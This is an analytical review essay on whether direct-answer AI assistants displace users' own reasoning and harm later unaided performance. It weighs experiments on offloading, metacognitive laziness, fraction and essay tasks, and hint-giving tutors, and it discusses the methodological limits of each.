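# Do direct-answer AI assistants reduce users' own reasoning, and can prompts to articulate and reflect counter this?

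## Direct answers, offloading and reflection

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give direct answers, meaning finished solutions or recommendations. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, note that assistants supply the complete answer by default, even to users who have not requested it.

Direct answers suit people who only need the result, but they may be a problem for people who are trying to learn or to stay good at something, because working out the answer may also be what builds the skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) traces this worry back to Plato's complaint against writing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now each offer a study mode that favours guiding questions. Researchers have also built assistants that ask users to explain their decisions or to look back at how they have used the AI.

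### Four replies to one request

Suppose a student has to work out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, a problem like those Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. She subtracts the numerators and denominators separately, gets 6/6, and multiplies to get 5/6. Unsure of her answer, she pastes the problem and her working into an assistant.

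| Kind of reply | What the assistant might write | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8, and 3/8 × 5/6 = 5/16. | Read it. She can compare it with her own working, but nothing obliges her to. |
| Hint | Put both fractions into eighths before you subtract. | Convert, subtract, multiply and simplify. She no longer has to choose the first step. |
| Question | When can you subtract one fraction from another? | Recall the rule, notice that her attempt broke it, and redo the problem. |
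| Comment on the attempt | The multiplication is fine. The mistake is in the subtraction. | Work out what went wrong there and repair it. She no longer has to hunt for the faulty line. |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) splits cognitive work into functions such as planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction. Each of these replies relieves the student of a different part, so it would be a mistake to rank them simply from less work to more. After the hint, she has less to plan but must still produce every number. After the comment, she has less to verify but must plan the repair herself. The question leaves her nearly all the work, which suits a student who half remembers common denominators but is useless to one who has never heard of them. A tutor that always withholds the answer and leads the learner to it with questions is called a Socratic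 tutor.

The kind of reply also does not determine what the student does with it. A student can click through hints without thinking or work through a direct answer line by line. Fan therefore distinguishes the assistance a system offers from the work the person does. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because experimenters can randomly assign people to a hint-giving assistant but cannot control whether they think about the hints.

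### Offloading and asking for help

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting the head to make sense of a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A reminder does no obvious harm, so Maier and colleagues use a narrower term, answer offloading, for the case that worries them. It means asking the assistant for the complete solution, so that the user does none of the thinking the task is meant to exercise. They rank it highest on a four-level scale, above no use of the AI, a request for guidance, and a request for an intermediate result (such as the value of the bracket above, 3/8).

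Psychologists made a similar distinction among schoolchildren long before chatbots. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, calls help-seeking executive when the student wants someone else to solve the problem, as with a ready-made solution, and instrumental when the student wants just enough help to solve it alone, such as a hint or explanation. Nelson-Le Gall rejected the traditional view that any request for help is a sign of dependence, and concedes that some problems call for executive help, but sees a danger in continually relying on others for more help than one needs.

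The terms "executive" and "instrumental" do not quite match the offloading categories, because they describe what a person intends, and a researcher with a chat log can see only the request. The classifier that Maier and colleagues built labels any request for the value of the full expression as a request for the complete answer, however the person phrases it. A student who wants the whole solution in order to study it is arguably seeking instrumental help, but she still counts as an answer offloader.

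Deciding how much to hand over to an assistant is part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thought. A student monitors when she judges whether she has understood a step, and steers when she uses that judgement to decide to try the next problem alone. If the judgement is wrong, the decision probably will be too. A fluent explanation makes misjudgement easy, because following a solution can feel much like being able to produce one. Metacognitive feedback is meant to address this problem. It is about how a person worked or used help ("You asked for the full solution on four of the last five problems") rather than whether the answer was right ("The mistake is in the subtraction").

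### Performing well and learning

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, distinguish performance from learning. Performance is what can be measured during practice or immediately after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember the material later and use it in new circumstances. Either can occur without the other. A newcomer to a city who rides the bus to work learns the route, but nobody can tell until she has to drive. A person can also get visibly better over an hour's practice and keep little of the improvement.

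An AI assistant can greatly widen the gap between performance and learning. A student who pastes every exercise into one will turn in nearly perfect practice work but may learn nothing. The relevant measure is therefore unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the same or a similar task once the assistant is removed. If the test comes only minutes after practice, even this is only a proxy for learning, because by Soderstrom and Bjork's definitions such an early score still partly reflects temporary performance.

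The best-known explanation of why difficulty can help learning comes from Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, who give every item in memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned the item, meaning how densely it connects with related things in memory. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at this moment. The higher the retrieval strength, the less storage strength a person gains by recalling or restudying the item, so a little forgetting makes the next round of study more valuable. Conditions that slow practice down, such as spreading it over several days, also make study more valuable, and the Bjorks call these desirable difficulties. A solution on the screen is very easy to reach, so on this theory rereading it should add little. Applying the theory to chatbots is an inference, though a natural one.

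*Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (Bjork, 2016) explains that having to generate a procedure, instead of being shown it, helps a learner only if they have the prior knowledge and cues to succeed. This case is the most relevant to AI assistants.

### Articulation and self-reflection

If direct answers reduce users' own reasoning, an assistant might counter this by prompting them to articulate and reflect. Articulation is putting one's goals, reasons or decisions into words, usually before or during the work. Self-reflection is examining one's own decisions or way of working and comparing them with alternatives. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (Ahn, Bach and colleagues, 2026) takes both from cognitive apprenticeship, a teaching model in which experts show how they think and gradually hand the reasoning over to the learner. In its example, a user wants to improve a chart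 about energy sources. An ordinary chatbot responds with a generic checklist, while the paper's assistant first asks the user to state the chart's purpose. Only later does it offer a hint, which leads the user to the idea of grouping renewables separately from the other sources.

People often articulate and reflect at the same time, which makes the two easy to confuse. A designer who tells the assistant "I want readers to see that coal fell, so I stacked the areas" has articulated a decision without reflecting on it, because she has not asked whether a line chart would show the fall better. A student who finishes a proof, reads a classmate's version half as long, and sees that some of her own steps were unnecessary has reflected by comparing her approach with an alternative, but she has not put this into words. A conversation log would include the designer's sentence but not the student's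 insight, so anyone who measures reflection from transcripts will miss reflection that people do not express.

### When is reasoning displaced?

Much of the worry about direct answers is that they displace users' reasoning. As a first definition, reasoning is displaced when a person would have done it without the assistant but doesn't do it with one. Some ordinary cases suggest that this definition needs refining.

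An experienced engineer who has an assistant multiply out a table of loads is offloading sums she would otherwise have done herself, but this seems harmless because she chose the formula and will notice if the total is absurd. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws the line at whether the user still constructs the solution strategy and evaluates the result. A student who uses a calculator for one multiplication does both, while a student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies the solution back does neither. The paper calls the second pattern cognitive surrender, a term it takes from Shaw and Nave. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

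*The Memory Paradox* (2025) argues that offloading causes problems only when it replaces the initial learning, which would make the engineer's offloading harmless. That looks too strong, because Bjork and Bjork hold that people need to use what they know to keep it accessible. An engineer who never does arithmetic again may find it slow to return. She may not mind that, but she would mind losing her sense of when a figure is wrong, which checking the totals still exercises. Her expertise is also limited to certain domains. Fan treats a skill as formed or still forming for a particular person in a particular domain, and the same engineer is a beginner when she picks up an unfamiliar programming library.

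A beginner who asks for a worked solution and studies it is a harder case. Her request looks like pure answer offloading because she has produced no part of the answer, but the solution displaces very little reasoning if she would otherwise have spent twenty minutes guessing. It may even make some reasoning possible, for instance when she stops to ask why the first line converts everything to eighths. (Psychologists call the advantage that beginners often get from solved problems the worked-example effect.) Much depends on whether she asks such questions. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, acknowledges that active readers who test their own understanding can learn things that apprenticeship could never teach them, but adds that few people become such readers on their own.

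A user who checks every step of an answer and corrects it where necessary has not surrendered her judgment, but the assistant has still done the planning for her. A person can agree with each line of a proof without knowing how to start one. If she is preparing for an exam in which she must start proofs, the assistant has displaced the reasoning she most needed. An auditor whose job is to find errors in other people's work would still be doing almost all the reasoning she needs.

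The first definition therefore needs a second condition. Reasoning is displaced when the person would otherwise have done it and it exercises an ability they want to build or keep. Whether reasoning has been displaced then depends on the user's aims, which an assistant often cannot tell from the request alone.

### The argument for assistants that ask

With these terms in hand, the case for replacing some direct answers with requests to explain or reflect comes to five premises.

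1. Given a ready answer, many users skip the reasoning.
2. The skipped reasoning would have built or kept their ability.
3. Asking users to articulate or reflect makes them do the reasoning.
4. Reasoning done on request improves later unaided performance.
5. Users will accept an assistant that asks.

Liu and colleagues explain the intuition behind premises 1 and 2 with the example of a mentor who keeps solving coding problems for a student. At some point the mentor sees that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, so the mentor stops giving solutions and talks about practice. Current assistants rarely stop giving solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant replies teach people to expect instant replies, and that people therefore miss the experience of working through a challenge themselves.

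The remedy could still fail even if all of that is true. A user who has to give a reason before the assistant will continue can just type "it looks better", which makes premise 3 false for that user. Another user may reason carefully about a chart's colours when the real problem is the data, or may not know enough to reason usefully. In either case the user makes a real effort, but premise 4 is false.

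Premise 5 is the least philosophical premise and perhaps the most awkward. Bjork and Bjork admit that they once thought, somewhat naively, that showing people the benefits of desirable difficulties would be enough to persuade them. These difficulties worsen performance immediately and help only later, so learners who judge a method by how well practice is going are liable to prefer the less effective one. A student who tires of a Socratic tutor can also switch to an ordinary chatbot.

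Experiments on these premises mostly report their results as either effect sizes in standard deviations or odds ratios. An effect size of this kind, often written as Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A value of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by its odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups, and 0.5 means the first group's odds are half the second's.

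## Do people reason less when an answer is ready?

Premise 1 is that many users skip the reasoning when a finished answer is available. This is hard to test because researchers rarely observe reasoning directly. Suppose a marketing trainee has an assistant draft a campaign plan and sends it to her manager twenty minutes later. She may have barely thought about it. She may have spent the twenty minutes checking the plan against last year's sales, reasoning about as much as usual but at a different step. Or she may have thought everything through but found it easier than before, and so would report less effort. Only the first case fits the premise, but a researcher who sees just the plan, or just her answers to a questionnaire, can't easily tell which case occurred.

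### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers can more easily tell whether people are thinking when an assistant is sometimes wrong, because anyone who checks its answers should catch some of the errors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments based on this idea. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people think past their first intuition. In the best-known question of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

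In the first experiment, 121 participants answered alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short rationale. Participants with the chat window consulted it on a little over half of the questions. They then adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

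The second figure overstates the problem. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it would have written 10 cents anyway. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, counting the questions on which they never consulted it. The faulty assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a third of the score people achieved alone.

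They did not seem to notice, so monitoring failed as well as checking. Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among participants who happened to get more faulty answers.

These results don't show how people reached their answers. A participant who works out 5 cents and then switches to the assistant's answer of 10 gets the same accuracy score as someone who never tried to work it out. Switching can also be sensible. GPT-4o was this unreliable only because of the hidden instructions, and Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy in some domains. Their third experiment partly answers this objection, because participants were paid for right answers and got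 feedback after each question, so they could learn that the assistant made mistakes. Faulty advice still lowered their accuracy, though the incentives and feedback seem to have made them less likely to accept it. The pattern also persisted under time pressure in the second experiment.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its faulty answers, with odds about three and a half times as high for each standard deviation of trust. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow them, with odds about a quarter as high for each standard deviation. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less often, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that they were choosier about its answers once they had consulted it.

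These experiments come closest of the studies in this section to showing that people reason less, because the group without an assistant shows what people could have worked out themselves. But the tasks were short puzzles, which presumably few participants wanted to get better at. Under the earlier definition of displaced reasoning, skipping such a puzzle is harmless unless the habit carries over to work that matters to the person.

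### What writers do while they have help

Essay writing is closer to such work, and it takes long enough for researchers to record what people do as they write. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 117 university students spend two hours reading about education and AI and writing an essay in English, their second language, and then one hour revising it. (This is Yizhou Fan, not the Aysa Fan who wrote about measuring skill formation.) For the revision, the experimenters randomly gave 35 students ChatGPT, 25 a live chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 automatic checklist tools, and 30 no extra help.

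The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than those of every other group, including the students who had the human expert. But the ChatGPT group showed no sign of having learned more. The groups did not differ significantly on a ten-question test about AI in education, or on a second test that asked students to apply what they knew to AI in healthcare. With groups this small, the tests could easily have missed a modest difference, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

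The study is best known for the term "metacognitive laziness", which Fan and colleagues use to mean depending on AI and offloading the work of steering one's own learning to it. Their evidence comes from software that logged students' page views, clicks and keystrokes. The researchers sorted these actions into processes. For example, they counted opening the marking rubric as orientation, which means finding out what the task requires.

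During the revision, students with ChatGPT planned and monitored about as often as students with no help, and they went back to the instructions and rubric more often. These counts do not support Aysa Fan's review, which describes the result as reduced self-monitoring. The groups differed in the order of their activities. Students with ChatGPT tended to edit, evaluate and return to ChatGPT in a loop, whereas students without help moved between their essays, the readings and the instructions. Students with the human expert moved more between the instructions and evaluation. Both the ChatGPT and human-expert groups read less than the unaided students, so the drop in reading may come from being able to ask for help and not from AI in particular.

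These traces are more consistent with students shifting their reasoning than with their ceasing to reason. A student who consults ChatGPT after every edit may be handing over her judgement or testing it against a second opinion, and her clicks would look the same in both cases. Fan and colleagues list the lack of a mature measure of laziness among their study's limitations.

Their experiment is also a mild test of premise 1, because they set ChatGPT to give advice and not to write the essay. Some students got around this by pasting in its example sentences. The researchers suspect that this explains part of the improvement in scores. If so, the improvement partly reflects writing that the students did not do.

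Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of reduced thinking in brain activity. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 people used a language model, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned. Those who had used the language model wrote without it, and those who had written unaided used it.

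Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes are coupled. They found it was strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used the language model, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. People who switched from the language model to writing unaided still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as under-engagement.

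Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 participants. They could not tell how the researchers had chosen which of up to 1,000 statistical tests to run, or whether the researchers had properly corrected for running so many. They also found that the study's paper gives opposite results in two places for who quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

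Stanković and colleagues have a more basic objection to the brain measure itself. In this study, a "significant connection" is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. By their count, the language-model group had more such connections than the unaided writers in one frequency band. Even a real drop in connectivity could reflect a change of strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation.

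The language-model users' difficulty with quoting is easier to interpret but less informative. People remember sentences poorly when they did not compose them, so the finding suggests that the language model composed much of the text. Search-engine users, who also had outside help, quoted about as well as unaided writers. We can't tell from this whether the language-model users were weighing the model's arguments while it wrote or waiting for it to finish.

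### What people report about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Participants described 936 tasks in which they had used it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether activities such as analysing or evaluating had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

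In this survey, people who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants tended to report that critical thinking took less effort with AI. In their written comments, however, they described spending less effort on gathering information or drafting, but more on verifying facts, fitting the output to their needs and overseeing the task.

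Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI text unedited may have judged it carefully and found nothing to change, so they asked participants about their thinking instead of inferring it from the finished work. But self-reports can miss lapses in critical thinking, because people may not notice them. Some participants named lack of awareness as a barrier to critical thinking, along with time pressure and the difficulty of improving an AI's response in an unfamiliar field. This last barrier matters particularly for beginners, because people can shift their reasoning from producing an answer to checking it only if they know enough to check.

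The instructions may also have shaped the replies. To explain critical thinking, the researchers gave participants examples such as checking the tone of a generated email and verifying a piece of code. These examples involve inspecting AI output, so participants may have recalled inspecting more readily than, say, planning. The survey is good evidence that professionals feel their work is shifting towards oversight, but it cannot establish how much they reason because it measured only the effort they perceived.

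Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, examined whether students' routine use of AI is associated with weaker habits of thought across all their coursework. In 2025 they surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities. The students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in AI, their use of it, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, needing to understand why things work, and thinking critically.

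The researchers analysed the answers with partial least squares structural equation modelling. In this method, researchers draw arrows between traits, each measured by several questions, and software estimates the strength of all the arrows together. Here one arrow ran from trust to routine use, and three ran from use to the habits. The arrow from trust to use had a strength of 0.64, meaning that a student one standard deviation higher in trust was predicted to be 0.64 standard deviations higher in use. The arrows from use had strengths of −0.66 for reflection, −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand.

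Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to the pattern, and prior experience with AI did not make students less prone to it. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a vicious circle in which routine use weakens students' habits of thought, which leads them to rely on AI even more.

The numbers cannot show that such a circle exists, because the researchers chose the direction of each arrow and the software estimated only its strength. The students were surveyed only once, so the same data could come from students who never liked reflecting and therefore hand more of their work to AI, or from students with two jobs who rely on AI and skip reflection because they are short of time. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign AI use at random, or at least follow the same students for several terms and see whether heavier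 use comes before weaker reflection. Choudhuri and colleagues write in places as if AI use had changed the students, but they state among their limitations that they report associations, not causation.

The questionnaire also may not separate reflection clearly from AI use and trust. To check whether two sets of questions measure different things, researchers calculate a ratio that runs from 0 to 1, and they usually accept anything below 0.90. The ratio was 0.81 for AI use and reflection, and 0.84 for trust and reflection. Both pass, but they are high for traits as different as trusting a chatbot and examining one's own understanding. Many students may have answered all of these questions from one general picture of themselves, such as being someone who works things out alone. At most, the survey shows that heavy users report less reflection.

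### Reasoning alongside ChatGPT

An experiment at Bocconi University in Milan gives some reason for optimism. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13 whole classes, with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance, to receive ChatGPT access, training in critical thinking, both or neither.

The training was a short game of twelve two-option questions about policies in an imaginary city. It used worked examples and feedback to teach students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link holds, and name conditions under which it would fail. Untrained classes answered the same questions without examples or feedback. Every student then wrote a recommendation of up to 180 words on how to make alumni more aware of the university's merchandise and more likely to buy it. Students with ChatGPT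 access could use GPT-4o for this, and those who had done the training saw a reminder to use the skills from the game.

Twenty trained master's students graded the recommendations from 1 to 5, with three graders for each text, and did not know who had received what. A language model scored the reasoning visible in each text. The researchers also measured how many ideas each text contained and how much these differed from each other and from other students' ideas.

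| Outcome | ChatGPT alone | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grade (2.09 with neither) | Up 0.86 points | No gain, perhaps a slight loss |
| Coherent logic | Up about 0.45 standard deviations | Up about 0.15 |
| Explaining why a cause has its effect | No clear change | Up about 0.55 |
| Naming conditions for failure | No clear change | Up about 0.85 |
| Difference from other students' ideas | No clear change | Up |

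Students who had both ChatGPT and the training kept the benefits of each, and the logic in their texts was somewhat more coherent than the separate effects would predict. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that being able to use ChatGPT does not crowd out a skill students have just learned.

The grades are weak evidence about reasoning. The grading scheme gave credit for marketing tactics such as reunion discounts and alumni ambassadors. A student who added that a discount would not tempt recent graduates on low salaries reasoned better but got no credit for it, and texts that named such conditions tended to score lower. The graders also agreed much less about texts written without ChatGPT, which would make any benefit of the training harder to detect.

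The scores for reasoning are more relevant, but they measure the text, and either the student or ChatGPT could have supplied the reasoning in it. A trained student could have remembered what a good argument needs and told ChatGPT to explain its causes and add conditions for failure, without working out the argument herself. The variety of ideas is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT alone did not make students' ideas more distinctive. That variety is the best sign in the experiment that trained students kept thinking for themselves while using ChatGPT.

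OpenAI draws a stronger conclusion in its public summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), claiming that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments", since they still had to decide what to ask and what to keep. The experiment did not establish this, because a student could have pasted in the whole case and submitted the reply. In the research paper, Asirvatham and colleagues are more careful, writing that they cannot tell whether students acquired knowledge or merely obtained output.

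OpenAI had a large part in the research as well as the publicity. Renda writes in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, an article on Bocconi's website, that the study grew out of a collaboration between the university and the company. Two of the twelve authors are affiliated with OpenAI, a third contributed while employed there, and a fourth was its paid contractor. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. However, readers cannot yet compare the plan with the analysis, because the paper omits the registration number. The stated reason is to keep the authors anonymous, but their names are on the first page.

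Classes were also randomly assigned as a whole, with only three or four in each condition. One unusually good class could have produced the smaller effects, but is very unlikely to explain an increase of 0.86 points.

The Bocconi students may have kept reasoning, but many of Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A puzzle has one short answer, and a person who adopts it has nothing left to do, whereas a recommendation leaves room to choose among ideas and add to them. The trained students had also just practised a way of reasoning and read a reminder to use it.

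Premise 1 is therefore most plausible when the assistant's reply completes the task and nothing prompts the user to think further. Much ordinary use may fit this description. Aysa Fan reports that Anthropic classified nearly half of the student conversations it examined as direct requests with minimal engagement. In Liu and colleagues' trials, some participants asked for solutions while others asked for hints.

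## Does unaided performance suffer afterwards?

Premise 2 is that the reasoning people skip would have built or maintained their ability. Researchers test it by giving some people an assistant, taking it away, and comparing their later work with that of people who never had one. A lower score can be hard to interpret. A student who copies answers for ten minutes and then does badly on her own may have missed practice she needed. Or she may know as much as anyone else and just resent having to work again, in which case she could do well the next day.

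### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had given the assistant every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer immediately. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

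The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people got reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. People worked on the three final problems without help, and the table shows the average share they solved or skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier / never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier / never had AI | Effect size for solving |
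|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 | −0.45 |
| Second (fractions) | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 | −0.20 |
| Third (reading) | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. But participants with the assistant could meet the fractions requirement by copying its answers. The researchers removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. In the worst case, if those 43 people had stayed and solved none of the final problems, the control group's average would have been about 0.54 and the gap would have vanished,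 so the exclusions alone could have produced the whole result.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers removed people who solved none of them. They lost about the same share of each group, 12% with AI and 13% without. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, and removed the sidebar before the final problems so that both groups saw a similar change on screen.

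With these repairs, the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time). The largest and best controlled of the three experiments thus found a small loss of accuracy and no clear loss of persistence. Aysa Fan's review gives an effect of about −0.42 for the trials as a whole, but that figure comes from the small reading experiment.

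A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so solve rates depend on both ability and willingness to try. In the reading experiment, the groups' solve rates differed by 13 percentage points and their skip rates by 7, so up to about half of the gap in solving could come from people who didn't try. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage that fast. If people come to expect instant answers, as Liu and colleagues suggest, unaided work may feel harder. Part of the harm would then be a loss of motivation, which could fade within an hour or build up over years of use. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so their results don't show which.

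### Who asked for answers?

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. The answer-seekers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The hint-seekers solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that asking for hints protects people. Someone who asks for a hint when she could have the answer may be better at fractions or care more about them. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups' scores on the first three problems, but three easy problems can't distinguish people very finely.

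The participants who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Both groups had worked without AI, so using the assistant cannot explain the difference. Those participants were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and the easy problems did not show it. The same may be true of the participants who asked for hints.

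### Two chatbots in Turkish classrooms

To test whether the kind of reply matters, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to three groups. One group practised maths with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used the same model with instructions, written with teachers' input, to guide students with hints. The control group had only textbooks and notes.

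During practice, students with the plain chatbot got grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those with the hint-giving one got grades 127% higher. On a later exam that all of them took without AI, the plain-chatbot group's grades were 17% lower than the control group's. The hint group scored about the same as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work.

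This is stronger evidence for premise 2 than Liu and colleagues' survey of their participants. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so neither the novelty of AI nor the general distraction of having it in the room easily explains why only one group fell behind. The most likely explanation is that the plain chatbot gave students solutions they could copy. Bastani and colleagues say the students used it as a crutch.

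The hint group's practice grades were more than double the control group's, but once unaided, these students did no better than those who had used a textbook. The study detected no deficit, though there may still have been one. Students who had used AI, including the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, as would a teacher who looked only at their practice grades.

### Programmers, and a test after 45 days

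Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. As Aysa Fan reports, developers with AI help scored about 0.74 standard deviations lower on a later quiz than those without it, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Their general programming experience did not prevent the lower scores. Screen recordings showed that developers who stayed engaged with the code tended to learn it, while those who delegated the work did not, though these developers too had chosen how they worked.

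All of these tests came soon after practice, so they are an uncertain guide to lasting learning. Barcaui waited 45 days before giving a surprise test to 120 Brazilian undergraduates, who had prepared a presentation either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional study. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Resentment at losing the chatbot is unlikely to explain a gap six weeks later. But Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who describe the experiment in a Stanford University review from November 2026, note that the chatbot users also finished preparing sooner. They may therefore have learned less per hour, or only studied for fewer hours.

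### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, kept study time the same and found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. In randomly chosen computer labs, students could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT already open. In the other labs, they could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, nearly all returned to take another test and write a second essay, again without help.

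On the first test, students without AI access answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). After a week the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), just short of conventional significance (p = 0.068). Students who had been given AI access also wrote somewhat better essays unaided, by 0.24 standard deviations, though this too could be chance.

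Part of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted doing so cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, a week later, supervisors saw no rule-breaking and students reported none. Cheating is therefore less likely to have affected the later result, although that result is less certain. Even with these doubts, the experiment shows no sign of the damage that Bastani and colleagues found.

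Students who had no AI access guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by about 25 points, more than six times the actual difference. Those who had access guessed 3 points, which was nearly right.

### Why do the results differ?

One explanation is that the tasks were different. Solving a fraction problem takes the same reasoning as the later test, so a student whose assistant solves it misses that practice. At Middlebury, the assistant could write the essay, but the test was on the essay's topic. Help with the essay left students more time to read, and those with AI access spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 more on reading and searching.

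This explanation fits the earlier definition of displaced reasoning, but it can't account for all the results. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study could also have let the AI write code and used the time to study the library, but they learned less.

Time limits matter too. The Middlebury students had to stay in the room for most of an hour, so unlike students doing homework, they had nothing to gain by finishing early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary school students, in which those who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the exam marks lost to AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well in exams. This suggests that part of the harm comes from stopping early, although the students were not randomly assigned to work longer, and diligent students may both work longer and score higher.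 But Shen and Tamkin's developers saved no significant amount of time and still fell behind, so spending as much time on a task is not enough if the AI does the thinking.

Incentives may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, and most of these adults presumably had no plans to get better at fractions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer and every point on their essays. Thirty tickets won $100 each. The students therefore had more reason to understand the material than Liu and colleagues' participants, who had more reason to finish quickly. None of these experiments varied the reward for learning while keeping the task the same, so they don't show how much incentives matter.

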